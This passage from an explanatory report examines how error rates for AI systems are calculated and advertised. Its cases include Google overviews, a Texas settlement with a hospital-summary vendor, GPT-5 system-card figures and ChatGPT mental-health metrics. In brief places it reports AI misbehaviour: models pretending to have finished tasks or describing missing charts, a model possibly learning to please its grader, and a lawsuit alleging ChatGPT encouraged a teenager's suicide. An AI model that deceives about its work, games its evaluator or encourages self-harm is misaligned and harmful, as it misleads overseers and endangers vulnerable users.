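If 8.5% of overviews were wrong, 7 million queries with overviews would produce about 595,000 wrong answers. At Google's rate, the same queries would produce less than one policy violation. Both rates can be correct if nearly all the errors are like one that the Times found, in which an overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. The two rates also describe different models, nearly two years apart, and different sets of queries.

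To connect them, someone would need a random sample of real searches, with each query's chance of selection proportional to how often people search for it, and each overview saved as the user saw it. Graders would then record whether the overview contained anything false and whether it broke Google's policies. About 3,000 overviews would be enough to measure an error rate near 9% to within a percentage point. That sample would be too small to measure violations as rare as Google reports, but an automated filter could scan tens of millions of overviews and people could check the ones it flagged. They would also have to test the filter on known violations to estimate how many it misses.

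Xu and colleagues have come closest to this from outside Google. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and had xAI's Grok compare each claim with the pages that the overview cited. Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, conflicted with one another on 1.4% and didn't mention 7.0%. These mismatches made up 11% of all claims, and 58% of the overviews contained at least one. Some came from the method, because weather pages had changed before the researchers read them and the program skipped sites such as Facebook and YouTube.

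This measures whether an overview is faithful to its sources, not whether it is true. An overview that accurately repeated the satirical article about eating rocks would pass. The sample was also unusual, because about half of the searches were about sports. Xu and colleagues had to rely on Google's public lists of trending queries, and they urge the company to give independent researchers structured access to its data.

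## Pieces Technologies and errors in hospital summaries

A state attorney general can investigate how a company arrived at a rate, while researchers can only ask. Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, investigated Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software uses hospital patients' records to summarize their condition and treatment for staff. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. In a September 2024 press release announcing a settlement, the Texas Attorney General (2024) called these metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. At least four hospitals in Texas used the software. Pieces paid no penalty and denied any wrongdoing.

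The two advertised figures are equal, since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000. That is odd if "critical" and "severe" are different levels of harm, because one would expect the worse error to be rarer.

### From 0.1% to 0.001% in three months

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%. In November, the company reported in *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (2023) that the total had passed two million and the rate was less than 0.001%, a limit 100 times lower.

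The two claims don't contradict each other, because any rate below 0.001% is also below 0.1%. The software may have improved, or Pieces may have checked enough extra summaries to support a stronger claim. But both releases lack an explanation of the change, a definition of "severe", and the numbers of summaries checked and severe hallucinations found. At the top of the August release, Pieces also wrote the rate as "<.001" with no percent sign, which means below 0.1%. Adding a percent sign gives November's figure, which is a hundred times lower. This may be a coincidence, but a reader could easily confuse the two.

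### How many summaries Pieces would have to check

Suppose a checker reads n summaries chosen at random and finds no severe hallucinations. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, each summary has a chance of 1 − p of being free of them, and the chance that all n are free of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

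p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 100 summaries contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%, and if 3,000 contain none, it is 0.1%. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no failures. The same rule gives the 21 million queries that Google would have needed for its "one in 7 million".

If the checker does find severe hallucinations, the sample has to be larger. The calculation is similar, but it adds up the chances of finding zero, one, two and so on, up to the number found.

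| Severe hallucinations found | Summaries needed to put the 95% upper limit at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,051,000 |

A single severe hallucination in 300,000 summaries would be an observed rate of 0.33 per 100,000. But the upper limit would be about 1.6 per 100,000, so the sample would no longer support the advertised claim with 95% confidence.

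By November 2023, Pieces had written enough summaries for a check of 300,000, though doctors could hardly have done it by hand. At five minutes per summary, the check would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one doctor. The company's chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, had also said in August that Pieces was "on track" for less than one severe error in a million summaries. Supporting that claim would take three million summaries without a severe error, about three times as many as the software had written by then.

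The rule of three also assumes that summaries fail independently of one another. In the August figures, patients had about 14 summaries each on average. Summaries of the same patient draw on much the same record, so if the software misreads something on Monday, it may well misread it again on Tuesday. A sample of 300,000 summaries could come from as few as 22,000 patients, and it would then provide less information than 300,000 unrelated summaries.

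Because a patient can have many summaries, the rate per patient is higher than the rate per summary. At 1 in 100,000, a million summaries would contain ten severe hallucinations. If each concerned a different patient, about one patient in 7,200 would be affected.

### How Pieces looked for errors

A company spokesperson described the method to Healthcare Dive. The system picks summaries at random. An "adversarial AI", a program that looks for faults in another program's work, compares these summaries with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries, corrects any severe hallucinations and comments on the changes.

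Random selection is a strength because it doesn't rely on busy staff to report mistakes. But if the physician reads only the summaries that the program flags, errors that the program misses are never counted. If the program catches a share c of severe hallucinations and no failures are found in n summaries, the upper limit on their rate is about 3/(cn) instead of 3/n. To support the advertised rate, a program that caught half of them would have to screen 600,000 summaries, and one that caught a tenth would have to screen three million.

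Having doctors read unflagged summaries would be a slow way to measure the share of severe hallucinations that the program catches. Even if the true rate were ten times the advertised one and the program caught almost nothing, a doctor who read 1,000 unflagged summaries would have about a 90% chance of finding no severe hallucination. An auditor could measure the share faster by planting a few hundred severe errors in test summaries and counting how many the program flags, though real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones.

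Pieces told customers that it contractually guaranteed "very low rates of severe hallucinations", which it audited through its own program, SafeRead. This guarantee gives Pieces a good reason to prevent severe hallucinations, but also a reason to classify borderline cases as less severe.

### What "severe" leaves out

The reported rate can vary greatly with the label. In a hospital pilot published in JAMA Network Open in 2026, physicians who gave safety feedback on 100 AI-written summaries reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to TechTarget. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that they judged none of the summaries likely to cause severe harm or death. A developer could truthfully report a rate of 25%, 20%, 2% or zero for the same 100 summaries. By the rule of three, the zero is compatible with a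 true rate of up to about 3%.

Even the ratings of serious cases depended on the grader. The physicians rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators then decided that it posed no risk.

Other studies indicate how many hallucinations are usually left out when only severe ones are counted. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, classified 10 of 19 hallucinations as "major", meaning that they affected diagnosis or management. X-on's *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* reports that 44% of hallucinations were serious enough to affect care decisions if uncorrected.

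If "severe" at Pieces meant roughly what "major" meant in those studies, the company's rate for all hallucinations would be about 2 in 100,000. The hospital pilot found 2 in 100, a thousand times that rate. Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* describes another test, in which researchers had two general-purpose models each summarize 50 medical notes. They found incorrect information in 21 of GPT-4o's summaries and 19 errors in Llama 3's. These systems differed from Pieces', lacked its checks and were judged by different definitions of an error. Still, the gap is so large that better software seems unlikely to account for all of it. A much narrower definition of "severe", or a flagging program that missed many cases, would help to explain it.

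A hospital can reasonably care more about an invented drug allergy than a wrong room number, so a severity label can be useful. But the developer should settle the label's definition before counting errors and publish it with the rate. Abridge, another company that sells AI-written clinical notes, has published definitions of its severity levels. It also acknowledges that many claims in its notes are borderline cases of reasonable inference, so graders will sometimes disagree about whether a claim is an error.

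How easily staff would notice an error matters too. Bednarczyk (2026) adapts a method of risk analysis that scores each kind of error on how often it occurs, how serious it is and how easy it is to detect. An invented dose that looks plausible may be more dangerous than an absurd one, which a nurse would question immediately. A single severe hallucination rate doesn't measure how easy the errors are to detect. It also doesn't count omissions, although clinicians in the X-on study rated 17% of omissions as clinically significant.

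People also tend to drop the word "severe" when they repeat the figure. The top of Pieces' own August release gives "<.001" as the "hallucination rate". D Magazine reported that just 0.1% of the summaries had errors. Even Paxton's office, while accusing Pieces of misleading hospitals, wrote of "an error rate or 'severe hallucination rate'" as though they were the same. A doctor who believes that only one summary in 100,000 contains any error has little reason to check the summaries.

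### What Pieces agreed to

Paxton brought the case under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, an ordinary consumer-protection law against false, misleading or deceptive statements in business. According to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024), the settlement was the first by an attorney general under such a state law to involve generative AI. The US Federal Trade Commission warned businesses in 2023 that a claim about an AI product could be deceptive if it lacked scientific support or held only under certain conditions. By that reasoning, a company could mislead its customers with a correctly calculated rate if it didn't tell them which errors it had counted.

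The settlement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which a company makes promises to the state without admitting that it broke the law. If Pieces uses a metric in its advertising, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how Pieces calculated it. Fox reports that Pieces may instead hire an independent auditor to "assess, measure or substantiate" how its products perform. Under that wording, a hospital might receive an audited rate without learning what the auditor counted.

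Pieces also promised not to mislead customers about its products and to warn them of harmful uses and misuses. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it must give customers documentation on the types of data and models behind its products, their intended uses, and any known or reasonably knowable risks to patients. The assurance lasts five years, though the state can end it after one if Pieces asks.

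The Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but the state imposed none. Under the section reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, a broken promise by Pieces would count as evidence of a violation unless the company could rebut it, and the state can reopen the matter at any time. Customers also keep their right to sue.

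### The dispute over the press release

Pieces objected to the press release almost immediately. In a statement printed in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said the assurance "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products" and that no evidence showed any risk to the public interest. It maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, using a severity scale it had spent several years building because the industry had no standard.

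The company has a point about the emphasis, since the state's allegations concerned advertised rates and Paxton's office published no example of a summary that had harmed a patient. But safety was still relevant to the agreement, which obliges Pieces to tell hospitals about risks to patients. Hospitals also had no industry-standard definition of "severe" to rely on, which made it more important for Pieces to publish its own.

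Paxton's office was inconsistent about how much it had established. It wrote in one paragraph that Pieces "made deceptive claims", and in another that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived" hospitals. The company's spokesperson said the investigation included an interview and extensive documents on the classification system, the supporting evidence and the calculations. The state could have used those records to repeat the calculation and question the definition. The office did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it had investigated, and it announced no measurement of its own.

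The settlement therefore did not produce a corrected rate. The state did not announce how many severe hallucinations it believed Pieces had missed, or whether it objected to the definition, the sample or the flagging. No court examined the evidence. Paxton's office told the public that Pieces had agreed to "accurately disclose the extent of its products' accuracy", but the duty to explain a metric applies only if Pieces advertises one. The company could comply by no longer advertising a rate, which would leave hospitals with less information than before.

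Hospitals kept buying the software. MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Ohio, chose Pieces in 2025, when the company had already produced more than 6.7 million summaries. At the rate Pieces advertised, at most about 67 of them would contain a severe hallucination. At the maximum rate it had claimed in August 2023, up to 6,700 could. The settlement did not require anyone to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

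## False statements in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card

When OpenAI released GPT-5, a family of models for ChatGPT, in August 2025, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported both the share of a model's factual claims that are wrong and the share of its responses that contain a serious mistake. Unlike Pieces, which advertised a rate without defining it, OpenAI explained roughly how it had counted each. GPT-5 is now several generations old, but the figures are detailed enough to show how much two honestly reported rates for the same model can differ.

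The GPT-5 family had two main models. The quick one, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, succeeded o3. OpenAI compared each with its predecessor.

### How OpenAI counted errors

OpenAI used prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations" and let the models browse the web, as ChatGPT does by default. It doesn't say how many prompts it used, what their dates were or how it chose them. We therefore can't tell how many were requests for things like poems, which leave little room for factual error.

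The grader was a language model with web access. It extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them for minor and major errors, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it distinguished the two. People then independently judged some of the extracted claims and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. That is plausible, since a program can search the web for every claim, which most people wouldn't have the patience to do.

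The 75% agreement rate is still hard to interpret. The grader marked only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as wrong. If people had checked an ordinary sample of those claims and disagreed with the grader on 25%, they must have called false at least 20.5% that the grader called true, which is the opposite of the pattern OpenAI describes. Presumably the sample contained far more errors than usual. That is a sensible way to test a grader, but the agreement rate then doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. Correcting the published rates would require knowing separately how often the grader misses errors and how often it marks true claims as false. The check also covered only claims that the grader had extracted, so it couldn't reveal false statements that the grader had failed to extract.

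OpenAI published the grader's full instructions only for a companion test, which used two public sets of prompts, LongFact (detailed answers about people, places and concepts) and FActScore (biographies). The grader in this test, o3, first listed the claims in each response, skipping anything imaginative and counting repeated claims once. It then took the claims ten at a time, ran up to three web searches for each claim, and marked it true, false or unsure. When the tested model had no web access, OpenAI instructed o3 to ignore any statement that no reliable information about a subject existed online, even if the statement was false.

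By this count, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. o3 graded both models, but this probably didn't help GPT-5, because o3 would tend to miss errors that come from its own misconceptions.

The instructions also limit the count to facts about the world, such as people, places and events. OpenAI reports some other false statements as "deception", including when a model pretends to have finished a task. In one test, OpenAI asked models questions about charts but removed the images. o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. A user might well call a confident description of a missing chart a hallucination.

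### Wrong claims and wrong responses

In the text of the card, OpenAI gives the results on ChatGPT prompts as reductions. The rate of wrong claims was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. In the same comparisons, the share of responses with at least one major error was 44% and 78% lower, respectively. The rates themselves are in the accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

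| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The two rates for gpt-5-thinking are almost equal only by coincidence. The first is the percentage of claims with a minor or major error, while the second is the percentage of responses with a major error.

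If both rates counted the same errors, the response rate would usually be much higher, because a response with many claims has many chances to go wrong. Suppose each claim has a probability q of being wrong, independently of the others. By the same reasoning as for the hospital summaries, the chance that a response with m claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If a model gets 2% of its claims wrong and makes 20 claims per response, about 33% of its responses will contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. A developer could still describe that model as 98% accurate.

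The chart allows the same calculation for GPT-5. If 7.2 correct claims are 95.5% of the total, gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response. The formula then predicts that 29% of its responses would contain at least one error of any kind, six times the 4.8% that OpenAI reported for major errors. For o3, it predicts 70%, compared with a reported 22%.

Leaving out minor errors accounts for some of this gap. Errors also cluster, because a model that misunderstands a question may get five things wrong in a single response. We can't separate the two effects, but we can use OpenAI's figures to set bounds on the share of responses that contained an error. The share was at least 4.8%. It was at most about 34%, because gpt-5-thinking made an average of about 0.34 wrong claims per response.

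OpenAI reported a 78% reduction in the share of responses with a major error, compared with a 65% reduction in wrong claims. If the formula held and both rates counted every error, the share of responses with an error would have dropped from 70% to 29%, a reduction of only 58%. The most likely explanation for the larger reported reduction is that major errors declined faster than minor ones, as users would want, although the remaining major errors may also have been concentrated in fewer responses.

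A model can also lower its response rate by making fewer claims. GPT-4o made about 7.8 claims per response and gpt-5-main about 6.5. If major errors were independent, shortening GPT-4o's responses to 6.5 claims would have lowered its response rate from 20.6% to about 17.5% without making any claim more reliable. That is roughly a third of the drop to gpt-5-main's 11.6%. The claim rate is a fairer way to compare models that write at different lengths, but someone who will act on a whole answer should care more about the response rate.

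### "45% fewer errors"

A company can truthfully advertise "45% fewer errors" whether its error rate falls from 40% to 22% or from 0.4% to 0.22%. In the first case, users should still check nearly everything. Major errors remained in about one in nine responses from gpt-5-main after a 44% reduction, and in about one in 21 from gpt-5-thinking after a 78% reduction.

The size of a reduction also depends on which older model the developer chooses for comparison. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 shows that the thinking version got 0.8% of claims wrong, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 1.1% for the original GPT-5. That is a reduction of 47% from GPT-5.1 but 27% from GPT-5.

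If Aigazine copied the numbers correctly, they also show how much a reported error rate can change with the measurement. In August 2025, OpenAI reported error rates for gpt-5-thinking of 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses. In the later card, the figures for GPT-5 Thinking were 1.1% and 7.3%. A change in prompt difficulty should have moved both rates in the same direction, but the claim rate fell by three quarters while the response rate rose by half. One possible cause is a grader that split responses into smaller claims, which would lower the claim rate without changing the response rate. A reader who compared GPT-5.2's 0.8% with the 4.5% from August 2025 would conclude that errors had dropped by 82%, but most of that drop would come from the change in measurement.

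### SimpleQA and declining to answer

OpenAI also tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Oumi later put to Google. This time the models couldn't browse. OpenAI reported the figures in the first two columns below, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
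| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |

OpenAI defines the hallucination rate here as the share of questions the model answers wrongly. The rate for gpt-5-thinking is 40%, about nine times its rate of wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts. The questions are deliberately obscure, and the model had to answer from memory.

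The improvement over o3 is also much smaller on SimpleQA, where gpt-5-thinking gave 13% fewer wrong answers, compared with reductions of 65% and 78% on ChatGPT prompts and more than 80% on the LongFact and FActScore prompts. The lack of browsing can't fully explain the difference, because the reduction on LongFact and FActScore was just as large without browsing. A model writing a biography can leave out dates it is likely to get wrong, whereas a SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact. GPT-5 may have become better at choosing what to mention without recalling many more obscure facts.

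A model gets its highest accuracy score by always guessing, and its lowest hallucination rate by declining to answer whenever it has any doubt. If it has a 10% chance of guessing a fact correctly, guessing on 100 such questions adds about 10 right answers and 90 wrong ones, while declining all 100 adds neither.

For example, the small model o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, each answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly. But o4-mini attempted nearly all of them, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half. The newer model's accuracy was only two percentage points lower, and its hallucination rate was 49 points lower. If the test added one point for each right answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

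A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines many questions. The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, had a lower rate than gpt-5-thinking (31% against 40%) because it declined 58% of the questions. It got about three in four of the questions it answered wrong. Readers need at least two of the three rates (right, wrong and declined) to tell a knowledgeable model from a cautious one.

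OpenAI has criticized tests that report only accuracy. In a blog post quoted in Futurism's *Lie With A Smile*, it wrote that most evaluations measure performance in a way that "encourages guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty". On AbstentionBench, which includes questions that have no proper answer, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking abstained on only 53% of the questions where it should have, though this was up from 44% for o3.

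### Outside tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested the later model GPT-5.5 without web search on AA-Omniscience, its own set of factual questions. It reported an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. To calculate the hallucination rate, Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which were 43% of the total. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 37% of all questions, which would be its hallucination rate under the method OpenAI used for SimpleQA.

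GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the same test, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower hallucination rates, at 36% and 50%. The measure is reasonable for describing how a model behaves when it doesn't know something, but it is a poor guide to how often a ChatGPT user will read something false. A headline that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 86% of the time" would be wrong under any of these definitions.

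This result doesn't test OpenAI's claims about GPT-5, because the model, the questions, the access to the web and the denominator all differ. Nobody outside OpenAI can properly test the 4.5% or the 4.8% without the ChatGPT prompts and the grader's instructions. The LongFact and FActScore results are much easier to check, since the prompts are public and OpenAI published the grader's instructions for them. An outsider who repeated those tests could confirm or dispute the claim that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, but would learn little about errors in ordinary ChatGPT use.

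### The cards of 2026

By May 2026, OpenAI had switched to testing its models on prompts they were likely to fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts. One represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, another comes from conversations in which users had flagged an error, and the third consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that the results "do not reflect production prevalence". It also changed the response rate to count responses with any factual error, so these rates couldn't be compared with the 4.8% of 2025 even if the prompts were equally difficult.

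The reductions varied with the prompts. According to The Verge (2026), OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the medical, legal and financial questions, and 37.3% fewer on the flagged conversations. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compared two newer models with GPT-5.5 Instant. The larger, GPT-5.6 Sol, had error rates roughly 60% lower on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* gave the per-response reductions on the medical, legal and financial questions as 62% for Luna and 68% for Sol.

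In September, OpenAI reported only one test of factual errors for GPT-6 Astra, on the flagged conversations. It measured how often the model made any error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was largest at the fastest settings, which use the least reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an early October update, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later that month for GPT-6.1 Terra, also report hallucination tests only on flagged conversations.

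Flagged conversations help show whether OpenAI has fixed known problems, but users can flag only the errors they notice. The set also consists of conversations in which an earlier model failed, and even that model would avoid some of the same errors on a second try because its answers vary. OpenAI partly corrects for this by running the old and new models on the same prompts. The comparison would still favor Astra if many of the flags came from users of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the set would then concentrate on Sol's weaknesses.

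OpenAI does have estimates for ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues' corrected figure for facts fabricated by GPT-5.2 works out to about 0.27% of turns. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's card for the same model reported major factual errors in 5.8% of responses, a rate more than 20 times as high. The paper's category is probably much narrower, and the two figures come from different prompts. OpenAI could have given either number to a customer who asked how often GPT-5.2 got its facts wrong.

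## ChatGPT conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance

Judging whether a chatbot has responded well to someone who may be suicidal is harder than checking whether it got a date wrong. OpenAI published figures on ChatGPT's responses to such users in October 2025. Two months earlier, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months.

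OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of conversation are. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and the last column multiplies each user share by that total.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
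| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million. OpenAI calls such conversations "extremely rare", which is a fair description of the percentages.

These figures estimate how often people show signs of distress in conversations with ChatGPT. They are not diagnoses or counts of people harmed by ChatGPT. OpenAI published much less about how often the model responds badly in these conversations, which is a separate rate.

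### Users and messages

The user shares are higher than the message shares because people in distress also ask ChatGPT about other things. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, 800 million users send 16 billion, and 0.01% of those is 1.6 million, or about three for each of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same calculation gives four messages for each person with signs of heightened attachment. These are averages, and a few people may account for hundreds of messages each.

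The calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI used different definitions for users and messages. The user figure covers conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The message figure also includes implicit indicators, and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The broader definition would presumably have put the share of users above 0.15%, but we can't tell by how much.

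### How often ChatGPT answers badly

OpenAI reported that updating ChatGPT's default model on October 3 led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behavior. It didn't publish the rates of such responses before or after the update. If 8 million messages a week (0.05% of 16 billion) contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a 65% reduction could leave 280,000 or 28,000 bad answers a week, depending on whether ChatGPT had been answering 10% or 1% of those messages badly. OpenAI must have estimated both rates to calculate the reduction.

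It measured the improvement in three ways and got quite different results. The last column is calculated from the scores in the post and in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Category | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Production traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Hard test conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer | 65% fewer | 90% fewer |
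| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 65% fewer | 61% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer | about 80% fewer | 95% fewer |

The headline range of 65% to 80% comes from the middle column. Clinicians found smaller improvements, but they compared the new model with an older one on a different set of conversations. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% to "additional safeguards and the improved model", so this figure includes the effect of the product's safeguards as well as the model.

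It is also unclear which responses fall short. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, which it calls taxonomies, but the post gives only examples of the results. A response that doesn't "fully comply" could encourage a delusion or just be slightly too warm. The post and the addendum also describe what appear to be the same test results differently. According to the post, 92% of the new model's responses to the mental health conversations complied with OpenAI's desired behavior, while according to the addendum, 92.6% avoided content that OpenAI's policies disallow, which a response can easily do without being what a psychiatrist would want.

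### Deliberately hard conversations

The August model scored only 27% on the mental health test. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, as it did with its other Challenging Prompts, so a high failure rate was nearly guaranteed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds that these are typically very long conversations in which the earlier turns already contain bad behavior from past models. Most people's conversations with ChatGPT don't start that way, so the score doesn't mean that the model failed 73% of the people who came to it with signs of psychosis.

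Testing on hard conversations can also make a new model look worse than the old one when it is better in real use. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant gave bad responses to 11.7% of the mental health test, compared with 5.6% for the model it replaced. But in a trial with real users, OpenAI found a slight improvement, though with low statistical confidence.

The scores aren't very stable either. In the October addendum, the August model passed 50.7% of the emotional reliance test. In the November addendum, published 16 days later, the same model passed 68.8%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, though it had warned that the tests were new and might change. The relative improvement was much more stable, with the October update removing about 95% of the failures by either set of scores. That is a decent reason to trust a comparison within one table more than any single score in it.

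OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives results for one model on both hard and ordinary prompts. In the mental health test, where simulated users tried to draw out bad behavior, 1.5% of the model's messages broke OpenAI's policies. When OpenAI replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations with the model, it estimated that 0.0027% of all outputs would break the mental health policy, more than 500 times lower.

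The denominator of the 0.0027% includes every request for a recipe or spreadsheet formula, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model fails people in crisis. That rate should be calculated only from conversations in which someone showed signs of a crisis. Dividing 0.0027% by the 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania gives a failure rate of 27%, but this isn't a sound estimate because the two figures come from different months, models and definitions. The calculation does show that a model can be "99.9973%" safe and still fail a large share of the people the policy exists to protect.

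The same division does not work with a later figure. In July 2026, OpenAI forecast that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% of ChatGPT responses under GPT-5.5 to 0.02% under GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the lower figure is twice the share of messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania in October 2025. One likely reason is that the policy also covers isolated delusions, which are less severe. OpenAI had also changed its forecasting method, and it cautioned that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behavior. Calculating how often ChatGPT fails a person in crisis requires counting bad responses and crisis messages in the same sample, under the same definition.

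### How far the experts agreed

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors worked on the October update. They wrote ideal responses, analyzed and rated the models' responses, or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses from the new and older models. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

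This agreement rate overstates how consistently the experts judged responses, because some agreement would occur by chance. Two experts labeling responses at random would agree 50% of the time if each called half of them desirable, and 68% of the time if each called 80% desirable. OpenAI didn't publish the share that experts found desirable, so readers can't tell how far the agreement exceeds chance. The company calls the reliability "fair".

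Two experts who disagree about 26 responses in 100 may still report the same overall rate, if each rejects 13 that the other accepts. If one expert is stricter, their rates could differ by as much as 26 percentage points. A score of 92% may therefore precisely record the automated grader's decisions, but clinicians could put the share of good responses well above or below it. OpenAI doesn't report how often its automated grader agreed with clinicians.

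The clinicians' figures also have a wide margin of error. The 39% reduction rests on 677 ratings, apparently divided between two models. If each model had half the ratings and GPT-4o's responses were undesirable 40% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would be roughly 23% to 51% from chance alone. Comparing the models on the same conversations could narrow the interval somewhat, but "about 40%" would still have been a better description than 39%.

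Platformer, a technology newsletter, took the clinicians' results as a sign that OpenAI still needed to improve. It also pointed out that people don't agree much on what a chatbot should do in these conversations. Referring a suicidal user to a crisis line seems better than nothing, but the user can easily ignore the referral. A grader might count the response as a success whether or not the user calls, because the grader sees only the conversation and not what happened to the user afterwards.

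City AM's article *ChatGPT* called the upgrade "an illusion of care" and suggested that the qualities that make ChatGPT engaging, such as its empathy and its tendency to mirror the user, may also create risks. If so, a definition that looks at one response at a time could miss much of the harm, because warm replies that are each acceptable might together help someone withdraw from their friends.

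OpenAI also uses the same taxonomies to train the model and to track its performance, so the model could learn to produce what the grader rewards without improving as much in clinicians' judgment. Ratings by clinicians who did not help write the taxonomies or the ideal responses would be a useful check.

### When most of the flags are false

OpenAI relies on an automated grader to find the relevant conversations, and two numbers describe the mistakes of such a grader. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Together with the prevalence, or true share of cases, they determine the rate that the developer observes:

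observed rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

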